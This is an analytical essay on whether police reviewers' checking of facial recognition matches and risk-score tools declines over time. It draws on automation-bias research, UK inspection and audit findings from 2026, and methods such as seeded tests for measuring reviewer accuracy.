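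If practice doesn't make people much better at comparing faces, losing practice probably won't make them much worse. A police force worried about its operators' accuracy should then test applicants and hire the best, and worry less about how many comparisons each operator does.

The argument has two gaps. If a trait is stable, people keep their rank, so the best operator this year will probably be the best next year. But all the operators could get worse together, and a ranking wouldn't show it. Specialist examiners also outperformed ordinary passport staff, perhaps partly because they learn a slow method of comparing faces feature by feature. Examiners can let this method lapse even if they keep their talent, especially when forty other searches are waiting.

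### How organisations drift

Skills do little good if the organisation no longer leaves staff time to use them. Jens Rasmussen, a Danish engineer who studied industrial safety, explained how this happens in *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997). He described work as having three limits. Beyond the first the organisation goes bankrupt, beyond the second staff can't cope with the workload, and beyond the third accidents happen.

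Managers cut costs to avoid bankruptcy, and staff find easier ways to work to avoid exhaustion. Both pressures move the work towards the accident limit. People notice cost and effort every day, but they don't know where the accident limit is until they cross it. This can happen without anyone being reckless. As with learned carelessness in a single operator, a shortcut usually has no bad result, so it becomes the normal way to work and the next shortcut starts from there.

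Several layers of protection can make this worse, because a person who skips one check sees no harm as long as another check catches the mistake. Suppose an operator and an investigator each catch 80% of false matches, and their mistakes are independent. Of 100 false matches, four get past both. If each becomes less careful because the other is there, and both catch only 50%, then 25 get past, about six times as many.

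One well-documented example is the explosion at BP's Texas City refinery on 23 March 2005, which killed 15 people and injured about 180. Workers restarting a unit after maintenance overfilled a tower with flammable liquid. A faulty instrument showed the level falling while it was rising, and a separate high-level alarm didn't sound.

The US Chemical Safety Board investigated and traced both failures back through the plant's checks. Before the restart, a supervisor told technicians who had begun testing the alarms that there was no time to finish, but the paperwork recorded the tests as complete. Liquid levels or pressures had been abnormally high during most restarts over the previous five years, and the company hadn't investigated these as near misses. BP had told its refineries to cut fixed costs by 25% in 1999 and asked for another 25% in 2005. The refinery had cut its training staff by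 more than half, and one control board operator was responsible for three units.

Investigators look for lost checks after an explosion and seldom visit plants that cut their budgets and had no accident, so accounts like this can make the link between cuts and accidents look too neat. But the Texas City investigators had the restart records, budgets and staff numbers from earlier years, so they could show that checks and resources had been reduced rather than just infer it from the accident.

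### More searches to review

British police have been able to run facial recognition searches on their national database since 2013, and for much of that time they have been under pressure to run more. Wilding and Milmo reported in *Hundreds of thousands of innocent people on police databases* that searches rose 330% in a single year. According to Biometric Update's *UK police urged to increase use of FRT*, the 2024 total was more than ten times the 2019 total, and the inspectorate responded by recommending that forces use the searches more.

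Forces have also made searches easier to request. The College of Policing's *Retrospective facial recognition (RFR) to identify suspects of acquisitive crime* presents, as an example for other forces, a scheme in which officers and staff choose and crop the images of a suspect themselves. Previously, a member of staff had to export the images by hand. That work was tedious, but it gave somebody a chance to say that a picture was too poor to search with.

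A tenfold increase in searches means that a fixed amount of checking covers a smaller share of them. A supervisor who examines 100 searches a year covers 1% of them when the force runs 10,000 and 0.4% when it runs 25,000, even if nobody has decided to check less. The increase doesn't prove that operators have less time for each search, because no published figures show how many operators there were in 2019.

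### What inspectors found in 2026

In November 2025 the Home Secretary, Shabana Mahmood, asked HMICFRS, the police inspectorate, to examine retrospective facial recognition. Its inspectors visited seven forces and the National Crime Agency in March and April 2026. HMICFRS published *How police forces and the National Crime Agency use retrospective facial recognition* in November 2026, with 16 recommendations.

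The inspectors found that investigators didn't always look for corroboration before acting on a possible match from retrospective facial recognition (RFR). LBC's *Police custody photos wrongly kept in facial recognition searches, watchdog warns* quotes their finding that some "didn't know that RFR results were intelligence rather than evidence". By intelligence, the police mean a lead they still have to investigate. In a small number of cases, officers had relied too heavily on the result and taken inappropriate action.

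Experienced investigators generally understood the limits of the searches, while less experienced ones often understood them less well. Biometric Update reports that the less experienced investigators were also more likely to request a search. A disproportionate share of the results therefore went to people who were less likely to know when to doubt them.

Forces are supposed to examine 1% of their searches, and the inspectors cited figures from the National Police Chiefs' Council on how many do:

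| What the force had done | Number of forces |
|---|---|
| Audited the required number | 2 |
| Audited more than the required 1% | 10 |
| Had not appointed an auditor | 7 |
| Had an auditor without access to the national database | 2 |
| Sent no return, or an incomplete one | 22 |

The categories add up to 43, the number of territorial forces in England and Wales. Twelve forces (28%) met the requirement, including the ten that did more than they had to. Auditors who couldn't open the database could hardly have audited searches of it, but some of the 22 may have done audits without completing the form, so we can't say that the other 31 forces did no auditing.

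One per cent is also a small sample. It comes to more than 250 searches a year in each of the two busiest forces, but fewer than ten in a force that runs under a thousand. If one search in ten had a serious fault, an auditor who checked eight records would have a 43% chance (0.9⁸) of finding none. Checking the paperwork for a search also doesn't establish whether the operator picked the right face.

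The inspectorate had trouble establishing what the searches achieved, because forces generally couldn't show that the searches had improved performance. This also matters for oversight, because a force that doesn't know how many possible matches led to the right person can't count the mistaken ones either. The inspectors couldn't establish with certainty whether bias in the algorithm had contributed to any wrongful arrests.

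Chief Constable Amanda Blakeman, the police chiefs' lead on the national database, told LBC that work had already begun in the areas covered by the recommendations. She said that the searches provide "investigative leads, not evidence" and that investigators must check further. This has long been the official position, so repeating it won't help unless it reaches the investigators who didn't know it.

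### A survey of database users

In a Home Office survey of 779 database users, published alongside the inspection, nearly two thirds couldn't remember any training on facial recognition in the past year. About a third didn't know that a match doesn't meet the legal requirement for evidence of identification.

These answers are more worrying than the inspectors' findings about investigators, because only trained and licensed users may run the searches. If about 260 of the 779 didn't know the legal status of what they produce, either their training never made it clear or they have since forgotten. Bainbridge's theory would predict forgetting, since an operator who sends a match to an investigator rarely has to think about the rules of evidence again. Each person answered the survey only once, so telling the two explanations apart would require test results from when they qualified.

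Most eligible users didn't take part, and those who did may not be typical. People who care about facial recognition are probably more likely to answer questions about it, so the real level of knowledge is probably lower than the answers suggest. Officers unhappy with their training might also have been keener to reply, which would make the training figure worse than the reality.

### The Information Commissioner's audits

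The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, has also been auditing police use of facial recognition. Its first five audits led to 107 recommendations, and the forces accepted 93 in full and 14 in part, according to Biometric Update's *UK ICO finds police facial recognition use mostly compliant with data regulations*. The ICO was generally more satisfied with live facial recognition than with retrospective searches. Its *Facial recognition in policing* calls the overall results mixed, with inconsistent compliance across the forces.

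Greater Manchester had the weakest result. The ICO rated the force's compliance for retrospective searches as "limited" because it had no policy for using the national database and hadn't defined who was responsible for what. Without a written record of what the checks were, no one can tell whether they have lapsed.

In a later audit of London's Metropolitan Police, the ICO made 18 recommendations about the force's retrospective searches and 11 about its live system. All three urgent recommendations concerned the searches. The ICO found that the force's data protection officer, who is supposed to provide independent oversight, "appears to be detached" from how the force manages these searches. Despite these problems, it rated both uses "reasonable" overall.

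Biometric Update reports that, for the live system, the auditors found the force didn't refresh its operators' training or officially record who had completed it. London's false alerts are too rare to keep operators in practice, so without refresher training their skills could fade. The finding is the audits' most direct evidence on skill decay, but it doesn't show that the operators had actually got worse.

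South Wales may show the problem even more clearly. A representative of the South Wales and Gwent forces told Computer Weekly that there had been "no false alerts for several years" and that the technology had never led to a wrongful arrest in South Wales. If so, the software is performing very well, and an operator who joined two years ago has never had to reject an alert. But the record would look the same if operators and street officers had accepted a few false matches without realising it, though people stopped by mistake usually say so.

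Essex Police stopped using live facial recognition before its audit because it had identified possible problems with accuracy and bias, according to the ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026). So oversight doesn't inevitably weaken over time, and a force can accept the drawbacks of stopping. But Essex was responding to a problem with its software, which outside researchers can test. They would need the force's cooperation to test whether its operators still notice mistakes.

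All these audits check whether forces comply with data protection law, including whether they have policies, keep records and delete images on time. Good review requires these things, but we can infer little from them about the error detection rate. A force could follow every recommendation while its operators accept whatever the software ranks first.

### The threshold that went up and came down

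In one documented decision, police gave up a safeguard under operational pressure. In 2024 the National Physical Laboratory found that, at the setting police were using, the national database's algorithm wrongly suggested people from some groups far more often than others. Parallel Parliament's *Police* records that Home Office ministers first learned of this in October 2024.

Police raised the match threshold in response. This reduced both false and correct matches, as expected from the trade-off between the two kinds of error. The National Police Chiefs' Council told chief constables about the change in November 2024. Later that month, after forces complained about the operational effects, it lowered the threshold again.

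The Guardian reported in December 2025 that the higher threshold had cut the share of searches producing a possible match from 56% to 14%. At 2024's volume of roughly 250,000 searches, detectives would have someone to investigate after about 35,000 searches a year instead of about 140,000, which helps explain why they complained.

The complaint was about lost leads, but a possible match may be wrong. No one has published how many of the lost leads would have identified the offender and how many would have pointed to a stranger, so neither the police nor their critics can show that their preferred setting was better.

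Liberty's *Facial Recognition* accuses forces of lobbying to keep a system they knew was biased because "the more accurate version produced fewer matches". Liberty is right about the lobbying, but the "more accurate version" was the same algorithm with a different cut-off, which made fewer false matches but missed more offenders. Those misses matter too, because some of the offenders will have gone on to rob or attack somebody else.

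The episode still fits Rasmussen's account closely, since a change that makes work harder will attract feedback much faster than one that makes it less safe. Detectives noticed within weeks that their searches were coming back empty. But when the lower threshold adds an innocent person to a list, that person may never find out, and the investigator who follows up the name may not either, so nobody was in a position to complain about that error.

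Lowering the threshold also gave human reviewers more work. Each search was about four times as likely to produce a possible match, and the extra matches included both offenders and strangers whom operators had to reject. The Home Office and the police chiefs told the ICO that, until a new algorithm was ready, they were managing the bias through extra staff training and oversight reporting, among other measures. Two years later, most surveyed users couldn't recall any recent training, and 31 forces hadn't shown that they met the audit requirement. The safeguards meant to compensate for the lower threshold were therefore weak or missing in many places.

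The regulator couldn't press for anything better in the meantime because it didn't know about the bias. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), deputy commissioner Emily Keaney said her office had learned of it only the week before, despite regular contact with the Home Office and the police. Ministers had found out more than a year earlier.

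The police introduced a safeguard and withdrew it within weeks, which put them roughly back where they had started, so even this isn't quite a case of standards declining over the years. It shows that the pressure Rasmussen described exists in policing and can quickly undo a safeguard, but not that it has steadily weakened the review of matches since 2013.

### Weak review or declining review?

The 2026 inspection found weak review, but one inspection can't show whether review had declined. Inspectors found people who mistook a lead for evidence, and audits that nobody carried out. They would have found the same problems if forces had never trained investigators properly.

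Some of the weakness may be unrelated to facial recognition. In September 2026 the same inspectorate reported on how well forces investigate crime. Of the 13 forces it had assessed under its new system, it rated none good, four adequate, seven as requiring improvement and two inadequate, according to Police Professional's *HMICFRS ‘extremely disappointed’ as forces fail to improve crime investigations* (2026). Officers who struggle with basic investigation will probably fail to corroborate a face match, but they would also fail to corroborate a tip from a neighbour.

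The investigators with the longest service were the most careful, which seems to be evidence against the idea that people grow careless with use. But most of them learned to build a case before face searches were routine. They will retire, and their successors may never have worked without the searches. Bainbridge had the same worry about automated plants that depend on operators who learned to run them by hand. The average investigator could therefore get worse even if no individual does.

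On a more hopeful reading, today's novices will learn from experience, as the veterans did. In ten years they would be as careful as the veterans are now, and the force as a whole would stay about the same. Inspectors who visit only once see both groups at a single point in time, so they can't tell whether the novices will become as careful as the veterans.

Two findings from Scotland allow a rough comparison over time. In January 2016 HMICS, the Scottish police inspectorate, reported that Police Scotland was making appropriate use of face searches on the national database and "complying fully with the current guidance". Computer Weekly's *Scottish police hold almost no data on facial recognition use* later reported that the country's biometrics commissioner, Brian Plastow, had found that the force carried out no audits or performance assessments of its searches, so nobody could judge how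 reliable or fair they were.

These two findings answer different questions, so they do not necessarily show ten years of drift. The inspectors asked whether the force followed the guidance it had, and the commissioner asked whether it could show that the searches worked. A force could fully comply with its guidance and still be unable to show this if the guidance never required it to measure anything.

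The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Joint assurance review retrospective facial search* counts 4,006 searches, of which 81, or about 2%, produced a match or a lead. Scottish operators evidently don't pass on a name every time they search. But the count doesn't show how many of the other searches returned faces that an operator examined and rejected, or how many of the 81 pointed to the right person. Nobody collected the figures needed to tell whether Police Scotland reviewed its searches better in 2016 than it does now.

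## Whether the findings carry over to policing

Police forces seldom know how many wrong recommendations their reviewers catch, so the prediction that review will get worse rests mostly on research from other fields. The argument has four premises:

1. People who oversee reliable automation come to check it less and miss more of its failures.
2. This results from general conditions: errors are few, other tasks compete for attention, feedback is weak, and the person checking pays little for a mistake.
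3. Police review has these conditions.
4. Nothing in policing offsets them.

If all four premises are true, reviewers' effective authority will decline unless police forces act to prevent it. But some of the premises are better supported than others, and the third is true of only some police tools.

### Licensed crews in a nuclear control room

Plenty of laboratory evidence supports the first premise, but most of it comes from students. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues describe a 2014 analysis in which three of them pooled 18 experiments on aids that automated a person's job to different degrees. While the aid worked, people with the more automated versions performed better and had a lighter workload. When it failed, they performed worse than people with less automation and had been less aware of what was going on. The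 researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder.

Jamieson and Skraaning pointed out in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* that only four of the 18 studies included anyone other than students. One of the four tested air traffic controllers and found no relation between the degree of automation and any of six measures, including workload and performance after a failure. That result is not conclusive, because the scoring method treats a difference as a tie unless it is statistically significant, so a small study that misses a real effect scores zero.

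Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, looked for the lumberjack effect among nuclear power station operators. Licensed crews in a full-scale simulator carried out test procedures on a plant's pressure relief system, either by hand or with a computerised aid that took over progressively more of the procedure. Crews with more automation were more aware of the situation, the opposite of what the theory predicts. They handled failures no worse, and their workload didn't change.

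Wickens and colleagues made five objections, and the most important one for policing is that the aid never failed. A valve in the plant failed to close, but the aid kept helping the crew follow the procedure. To test the theory, the researchers would have needed an aid that recommended a wrong step or didn't mention a critical fault. The nuclear experiment therefore doesn't cover an operator who receives a false match, because that operator is relying on an aid that is wrong.

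They also objected that the awareness test asked crews which readings were important rather than what the readings were. An operator can know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open. The experiment didn't measure routine performance, so it couldn't show whether better routine performance came with worse handling of failures. Eight crews in each condition may also have been too few to reveal a difference in how they handled failures. Finally, the crews' own ratings suggested that they felt more out of touch with the work when the aid did more of it, as the theory predicts.

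In *The Harder They Fall* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning answered each point and kept their sceptical conclusion. They had already defended the awareness test in a 2018 talk, *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, saying it had worked well in another experiment at the same laboratory.

The talk describes other control-room studies with similar results. In a 2009 experiment, automation took a simulated plant from a cold start to half power, and operators had to step in when something broke. The researchers expected operators to lose track of the process. They found 17 events that looked like this, but after experts examined them, Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the expected loss of performance had not occurred. In an earlier experiment, more automation sped up routine work without making anyone worse at handling failures. The participants worked alone and could ignore the aid.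 The talk is inconsistent about whether they were mostly engineers or licensed operators.

Jamieson and Skraaning are right that nobody should assume professionals behave like students, and Wickens and colleagues accept that the question is still open for real workplaces. But the nuclear studies compared amounts of automation and didn't follow anyone over time. A crew that behaves well during a few simulated scenarios could still check an aid's output less after using it for five years.

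Nuclear crews may also perform well because they work in teams, hold licences and practise for failures in simulators. Police operators lack this combination. In the Home Office survey, nearly two thirds of users of the national database couldn't remember any facial recognition training in the past year. So the lumberjack effect could occur in a police office even if it doesn't occur in nuclear control rooms.

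The first premise therefore holds in the laboratory over minutes or hours. The airline observations show that experienced crews skip checks, but they don't show that crews skip more checks than they used to.

### What the experimenters changed

A 1996 diagram by Victor Riley, included in MITRE's *Nothing Can Go Wrong* (2021), shows what influences people's use of automation. Solid arrows mark influences with experimental support, and dotted arrows mark those researchers had only proposed. The four conditions in the second premise need to be sorted the same way, because a researcher can only show that a condition matters by changing it while holding the others constant.

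Researchers have shown that having an aid at all makes a difference. *Automation*, a report for NASA by Linda Skitka, describes an experiment in which 80 students did a simple flight task, tracking a target with a joystick and responding to 100 events on gauges and a map. Half had an aid that announced the events and told them what to do, but it failed to announce six of them. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six events (41%), while students without it missed 0.18 (3%). Boredom can't explain the gap because both groups spent equally long at the screen.

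Students who used the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it. A police force could likewise get better results overall but perform worse in the cases where the tool fails.

The effect of rare errors is also well tested, at least for faces, because experimenters varied how many pairs were mismatches. There is good evidence that competing tasks matter, because the complacency in the 1993 flight simulator disappeared when people had only the gauges to watch. That result is a problem for the second premise. If a single missing condition can prevent complacency, a police operator who only compares faces may not become complacent in that way, however accurate the software is.

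The effect of weak feedback is harder to predict. Feedback could make a reviewer more or less careful, depending on whether it draws attention to the tool's mistakes or mainly confirms its successes. People in the Berlin life-support experiments checked more after they had seen the aid fail, which suggests that reviewers who never learn of a failure will check less. But in some of the face-matching experiments, people learned from feedback that mismatches were rare and became readier to accept the next pair. No one has tested what happens when working reviewers get no feedback for months.

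The effect of facing personal consequences for a mistake is mostly inferred, because researchers can tell volunteers that they will have to answer for their work but can't put them in an aircraft that might crash. Researchers also haven't tested how the conditions combine. Rare errors, a heavy caseload and no feedback could together be much worse than any one of them, or the rarity of errors might cause most of the harm and the other two add little.

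### How much police work resembles flying

Most police reviewers make a decision when they receive an alert or a candidate list, whereas a pilot has to watch instruments for hours and notice a failure without being alerted. This makes decline less likely in policing, because the alert interrupts any daydreaming and a reviewer can't miss a false match by looking away at the wrong moment.

But people don't always check an aid's advice, even when they have to decide whether to follow it. Skitka's aid also gave six wrong instructions, and the students could see the gauges or map that contradicted them. They knew that these instruments were always accurate and that the aid was not. They still followed 3.92 of the six on average, and 23% of them followed all six. Following a wrong instruction resembles accepting a false match much more closely than missing a warning light does.

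Police tools can also fail silently, as the aid did when it announced nothing. A "low" result from VioGén works much like a missing alarm, since nothing prompts anyone to look again until the next assessment. An officer beside a camera van may stop scanning the crowd for wanted people because the cameras are doing it. If the software misses someone, that officer is then less likely to notice than a constable on an ordinary patrol.

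Continuous monitoring can also be easier when, as in railway signalling, operators can anticipate when they will need to concentrate. Before their main study, Balfe and colleagues noticed five levels of attention among signallers as they monitored. At the highest, the signaller stared at one spot with a hand on the trackerball, waiting for the right moment to step in. At the next, the signaller scanned the screens, apparently expecting to step in but not yet sure where. Signallers can save their attention for the difficult moments because the timetable and their knowledge of the software help them predict these. A face search operator gets some warning from a blurred image, but none from a clear picture of an innocent lookalike.

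Feedback differs much more between aviation and policing. A pilot who accepts a wrong setting often sees the aircraft do something unexpected within minutes. An investigator who accepts a false match may not find out until a court drops the case months later, and the operator who supplied the name may never find out. A simple model shows why slow or missing feedback makes oversight more likely to decline.

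As before, *e* is the tool's error rate and *d* is the reviewer's error detection rate. Let *q* be the chance that the reviewer later finds out about an error he or she accepted. The reviewer is reminded that the tool can fail either by catching an error or by hearing about one, so the share of recommendations that lead to a reminder is

reminders = *e*[*d* + (1 − *d*)*q*]

If every accepted error is later discovered (*q* = 1), the reminder rate equals the error rate, *e*, however careless the reviewer is. With a 5% error rate, that is one reminder in every 20 recommendations. If only one accepted error in 20 is discovered, a careful reviewer who catches 80% of errors gets a reminder about once in 25 recommendations, while a careless one who catches 20% gets a reminder about once in 83. At one search a week, the careless reviewer would go more than a year and a half between reminders.

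A reviewer who becomes less careful has a chance to recover if good feedback keeps revealing the tool's mistakes. When feedback is poor, the reviewer is reminded of those mistakes almost only by catching them, which happens less often as the reviewer gets worse. The model doesn't include warnings from colleagues or news stories, and it can't be used to estimate how much a reminder helps. It still gives some reason to expect oversight of live facial recognition to hold up better than oversight of retrospective searches, provided that the street officer tells the operator when a match was wrong.

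The third difference is who gets hurt. A pilot who misses a failure may die with the passengers, whereas a false match harms the suspect rather than the police operator who accepts it. Reviewers with less to lose would probably check less, so this difference also makes decline more likely in policing. The effect is probably smaller than it seems, though, because the airline crews skipped checks even when their own lives were at risk.

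Signallers are more like police than pilots are in this respect, because they aren't on the trains. They often step in anyway, perhaps because a bad decision soon makes a train late. Officers on the street do face some danger, but it comes from wanted people. An officer who has been told that a man is violent may find it safer to detain him first and question the match afterwards.

The third premise also assumes that errors are rare and that the person checking has many other tasks, and police tools vary widely on both counts. Only about one in 208 of London's live alerts was false, while nearly every face on a candidate list belongs to the wrong person. An investigator with a full caseload has plenty of competing work, but an operator who runs searches all day may have none. No common police tool clearly meets all four conditions strongly. The closest case is an investigator who receives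 a name from a retrospective search, because the investigator has other cases waiting and gets little feedback, and the harm from a mistake falls on an innocent stranger. How rare errors are at that stage depends on how well the operator screened the candidate list.

### Would distrust protect the reviewer?

Use of a tool doesn't always grow. Kentucky's judges drifted back to their own habits, and Dutch intelligence officers ended up replacing the software's judgement with their own. These cases are exceptions to the fourth premise. People who know police officers may doubt that they would ever defer to a computer, but distrust protects a suspect only if it leads the reviewer to reject wrong recommendations more often than right ones.

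The students in Skitka's experiment underestimated how reliable their aid was. They guessed that it announced 81% of events, when it announced 94%, and that about 18% of its instructions were wrong, three times the true figure. Yet they followed nearly two thirds of the wrong instructions. An officer can likewise distrust the software in general and still accept its next match, because checking a particular match takes more effort than having general doubts.

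Distrust may also be unstable. Balfe and colleagues cite research in which people who expected the most from automation lost the most trust when it failed. If a force introduces a tool enthusiastically, its officers could therefore start ignoring it after it first leads to a mistaken arrest. They would accept fewer false matches for a while, but would also miss people the police had good reason to look for.

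### Courts and defence lawyers

Defence lawyers have a strong reason to challenge a false match, whereas no one in a cockpit has the job of proving the autopilot wrong. Officers might check each identification more carefully if they expected a lawyer to question them about it. This is probably the best reason to think that the danger in policing is smaller than findings from aviation suggest.

Most recommendations never reach a lawyer, however. Some only lead police to stop someone in the street, ask a few questions and let the person go. Patrol forecasts and low risk scores don't produce a defendant either. Even when there is a prosecution, the defence may not know that software suggested the suspect. Kimberlee Williams didn't know this about her own case for years after her arrest.

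The rule that a face match is only a lead also keeps the match out of court. White and colleagues wrote in 2021 that they knew of no case in which anyone had submitted a one-to-one comparison by facial recognition software as evidence in court. They added that courts rely instead on human experts, who make mistakes and whose expertise often has an unclear basis. A court normally examines the evidence police gathered after the match, such as a witness's choice from a line-up. If the witness picks the same wrong person as the software, the defence lawyer has to challenge someone who sincerely believes they recognised the defendant, and the original match may hardly come up.

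Courts are also slow. Jalil Richardson spent 86 days in jail before prosecutors corrected the mistake and dropped the charges against him. The person who ran the search learns nothing from a dropped charge unless somebody tells them about it. Courts therefore offset the conditions under which oversight declines mainly in contested cases where the defence knows about the software.

### What reviewers have to answer for

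*Accountability and Automation Bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) tested whether holding people accountable for their work reduces automation bias. In a simulated flight task, students held accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer automation-bias errors than students who weren't held accountable. Holding students accountable for other parts of the task, such as how quickly they responded, didn't bring the same benefit.

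Another experiment suggests that accountability helps. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students identified targets in a simulated combat task with an aid that was right 60% or 80% of the time. Those with the worse aid made more identification errors, but the difference disappeared among students who were held accountable. The worse aid was wrong 40% of the time, so diligent students had many errors to catch. It is unclear whether accountability would help as much with a tool that is almost always right, since an officer could check it carefully for months without finding an error.

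Professional pilots responded differently from the students. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues varied how accountable airline pilots were during simulated flights, and the pilots' performance didn't change significantly. When the researchers reanalyzed their data, they found that pilots who felt accountable for how they worked with the automation were more likely to double-check it and made fewer errors. The researchers hadn't assigned pilots to feel that way, so careful people may both check more and feel more accountable.

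One explanation for the difference is that pilots already feel accountable, so an experimenter can't make them feel much more so. Police officers also answer to supervisors, courts and complaints bodies, and might be equally hard to influence. If so, the result for students overstates what a force could gain from telling its reviewers they are responsible for their decisions.

The kind of accountability officers face probably matters more than the amount. A sergeant who asks why a search took so long holds the operator to account for speed. To hold the operator to account for accuracy, the sergeant would have to know which accepted matches were wrong, and the 2026 inspection found that forces generally couldn't show what their searches had achieved. Officers are therefore under plenty of pressure, but little of it is pressure to be accurate, which is the kind that helped in Skitka's experiment.

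The fourth premise is too strong. In live facial recognition, the officer on the street is a good safeguard because they can ask for a name and documents within minutes, and in some prosecutions the defence lawyer is another. The premise is close to true for low risk scores and for retrospective searches that nobody contests.

### Getting worse quickly or slowly

Even if all four premises are true, it doesn't follow that a reviewer gets a little worse each year. The changes in the experiments happened quickly. In the 1993 flight simulator, people with constant automation fell behind after about 20 minutes. People who saw software's verdicts on pairs of faces became more willing to accept matches within the first 40 pairs. A police operator might therefore lose most of their carefulness in the first few weeks and then stay at the same level for ten years.

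The Australian passport staff fit this second pattern, in which everyone soon settles at a similar level. Those with long service were no less accurate than recent recruits. The same result would appear if length of service had no effect, or if careless staff had left. A police force that first measured its operators after a year would see stable performance whether or not their accuracy had fallen earlier, and might wrongly conclude that nothing had been lost.

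Oversight would keep declining over a longer period only if something kept changing. Skills can fade further with each year of disuse, and investigators who learned to build a case without the software eventually retire. Managers can add searches faster than they add staff. Better software makes errors rarer, as has already happened in London, and a reviewer with the same habits then misses a larger share of them.

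Most of these changes happen to the job or the workforce, so they would affect both a recruit in 2026 and someone who started in 2016. The claim that review gets worse over the years is therefore separate from the claim that reviewers get worse with experience, and there is better evidence for it. Moving operators to other duties every two years would do little about the main causes, because their replacements would face the same queue and the same rare errors.

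### The conditions compared

The table rates how far the evidence for each condition applies to police work. The ratings are judgements, because no study has measured the same condition both in a laboratory and in a police force.

| Condition for decline | Evidence and its field | How strongly it carries over | Police tool most exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations are rare | Face-matching experiments with students and document checkers | Strongly for a greater readiness to accept matches; nobody has tested errors as rare as London's | Live facial recognition |
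| Other tasks compete for attention | Flight simulator experiments with non-pilots | Moderately for busy investigators and street officers, weakly for full-time operators | Retrospective search, once a name reaches the investigator |
| Reviewers seldom learn of their mistakes | Life-support simulations and face matching, both over short periods | Moderately; the reasoning is good, but feedback can also teach people that errors are rare | Risk scores and retrospective search |
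| Somebody else bears the harm | Accountability experiments, which helped students but not pilots | Weakly, because pilots skip checks despite the danger to themselves | Retrospective search |
| Overriding takes more work than accepting | Comparisons between Spanish police and American judges | Moderately; the evidence comes from the right kind of work, but nobody varied the burden | Domestic violence risk scores |
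| Reviewers get little practice without the tool | Airline pilots and Polish endoscopists | Weakly for comparing faces, perhaps more for building a case | Retrospective search |
| The tool does most of the job | Laboratory studies, mostly of students; nuclear crews showed no loss | Disputed | Phone apps that return a name |

Retrospective search appears most often in this section, although camera vans get most of the public attention. When the operator of a live system makes a mistake, an officer on the street can correct it within minutes, but after a retrospective search, the next chance to catch a mistake may be when police arrest someone at home. This section leaves out place-based crime forecasts because officers can hardly ever tell whether one was wrong, so it is unclear what a decline in detecting errors would mean.

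### Has anyone followed police reviewers over time?

No well-known study of police tools has given the same reviewers wrong recommendations over several years and counted how many they rejected, though a force may have done this privately or in little-noticed research. White and colleagues noted in 2021 that even the published operational tests of live facial recognition hadn't reported how accurate the human operators were, a figure researchers would need as a baseline.

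The studies that lasted for years, on Dutch crime forecasts and Kentucky bail decisions, recorded how people used a tool but not how many of its errors they caught. For VioGén there is only the acceptance figure from 2014.

The prediction that police reviewers get worse over the years therefore still needs testing, though it is better supported for some tools than for others. A force could test it without waiting for academics. Measuring new reviewers in their first month and again after one, two and three years, with equally difficult false matches each time, would let the force distinguish an early drop from a slow decline. The force would also need to test each year's recruits, because if later recruits started out worse than earlier ones, the cause would more likely be the job or the hiring than years of service.

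## How to detect decline and what counters it

A police force couldn't track how attentive its reviewers are over three years using the figures it already keeps. Override counts fall when reviewers stop paying attention, but they also fall when the tool improves. Agreement rates have the same flaw.

Training records only show who attended a course, and trainees often praise courses that don't work, as White and colleagues point out. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) describes a similar problem in aviation. The US Federal Aviation Administration began encouraging airlines in 2013 to let pilots fly by hand more, but three years later a government inspector general found that the agency was poorly placed to determine how often pilots did.

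Complaints come only from people who realise that something went wrong and think it worth reporting. A force that doubles its searches can also expect about twice as many complaints, even if its reviewers are as careful as before.

### How many errors a comparison needs

Suppose operators rejected 80% of false matches in their first year, and a supervisor suspects that the rate has since fallen to 60%. Ten cases won't settle it, because operators who still catch 80% will miss four or more out of ten about one time in eight. The number of wrong recommendations needed in each period is

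*n* = [1.96√(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + 0.84√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Here *p*₁ is the old detection rate, *p*₂ is the new one and *p̄* is their average. The 1.96 limits the chance of reporting a change that didn't happen to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of noticing one that did. For a fall from 80% to 60%, *n* is 82. The table converts this into London's live alerts, of which 10 in 2,077 were false:

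| Fall in error detection rate | Wrong recommendations needed per period | London alerts needed per period | Years per period at 2024–25 volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% to 40% | 23 | 4,800 | 2.3 |
| 80% to 60% | 82 | 17,000 | 8 |
| 80% to 70% | 294 | 61,000 | 29 |

London's police would need about sixteen years to confirm that their operators had started missing twice as many false matches, because they would have to compare two periods. The force would have changed its software several times by then. Combining alerts from every force in the country would be quicker, but the average could hide one force whose operators had become much worse.

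Retrospective searches routinely return wrong candidates, but forces seldom learn which accepted candidates were wrong. They need seeded tests, which put cases with known answers into a reviewer's ordinary work.

### How airports test their screeners

Airport security has the same shortage of real errors, because hardly any bag contains a bomb. The usual solution is software that adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the picture of a passenger's bag and records whether the screener notices (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022, *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*). Many countries require airports to do this. The idea is older than airport screening. *One year later*, by Schwaninger and Wales, traces it to a 1964 discussion of radar monitors and industrial inspectors.

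The best evidence that these tests work comes from one European airport. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data as a measure of performance*, analysed 1,199,838 inserted images that 728 screeners had seen over four years. About 100 images per screener were enough for a reliability of 0.7, meaning roughly that scores from two such sets would correlate at 0.7. This held only if screeners missed more than a tenth of the images because they were hard enough. The scores also predicted how screeners did in covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint.

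If police work is similar, a force needs about 82 false matches to judge its operators as a group, but about 100 for each operator it judges individually. An operator who runs one search a week would do more tests than real searches if given 100 test cases a year. For occasional users, a force could measure the group instead, giving each person a few cases. The calculation assumes that every decision is independent, which forty decisions by one careless operator would not be, so spreading the cases across operators also makes the result more trustworthy.

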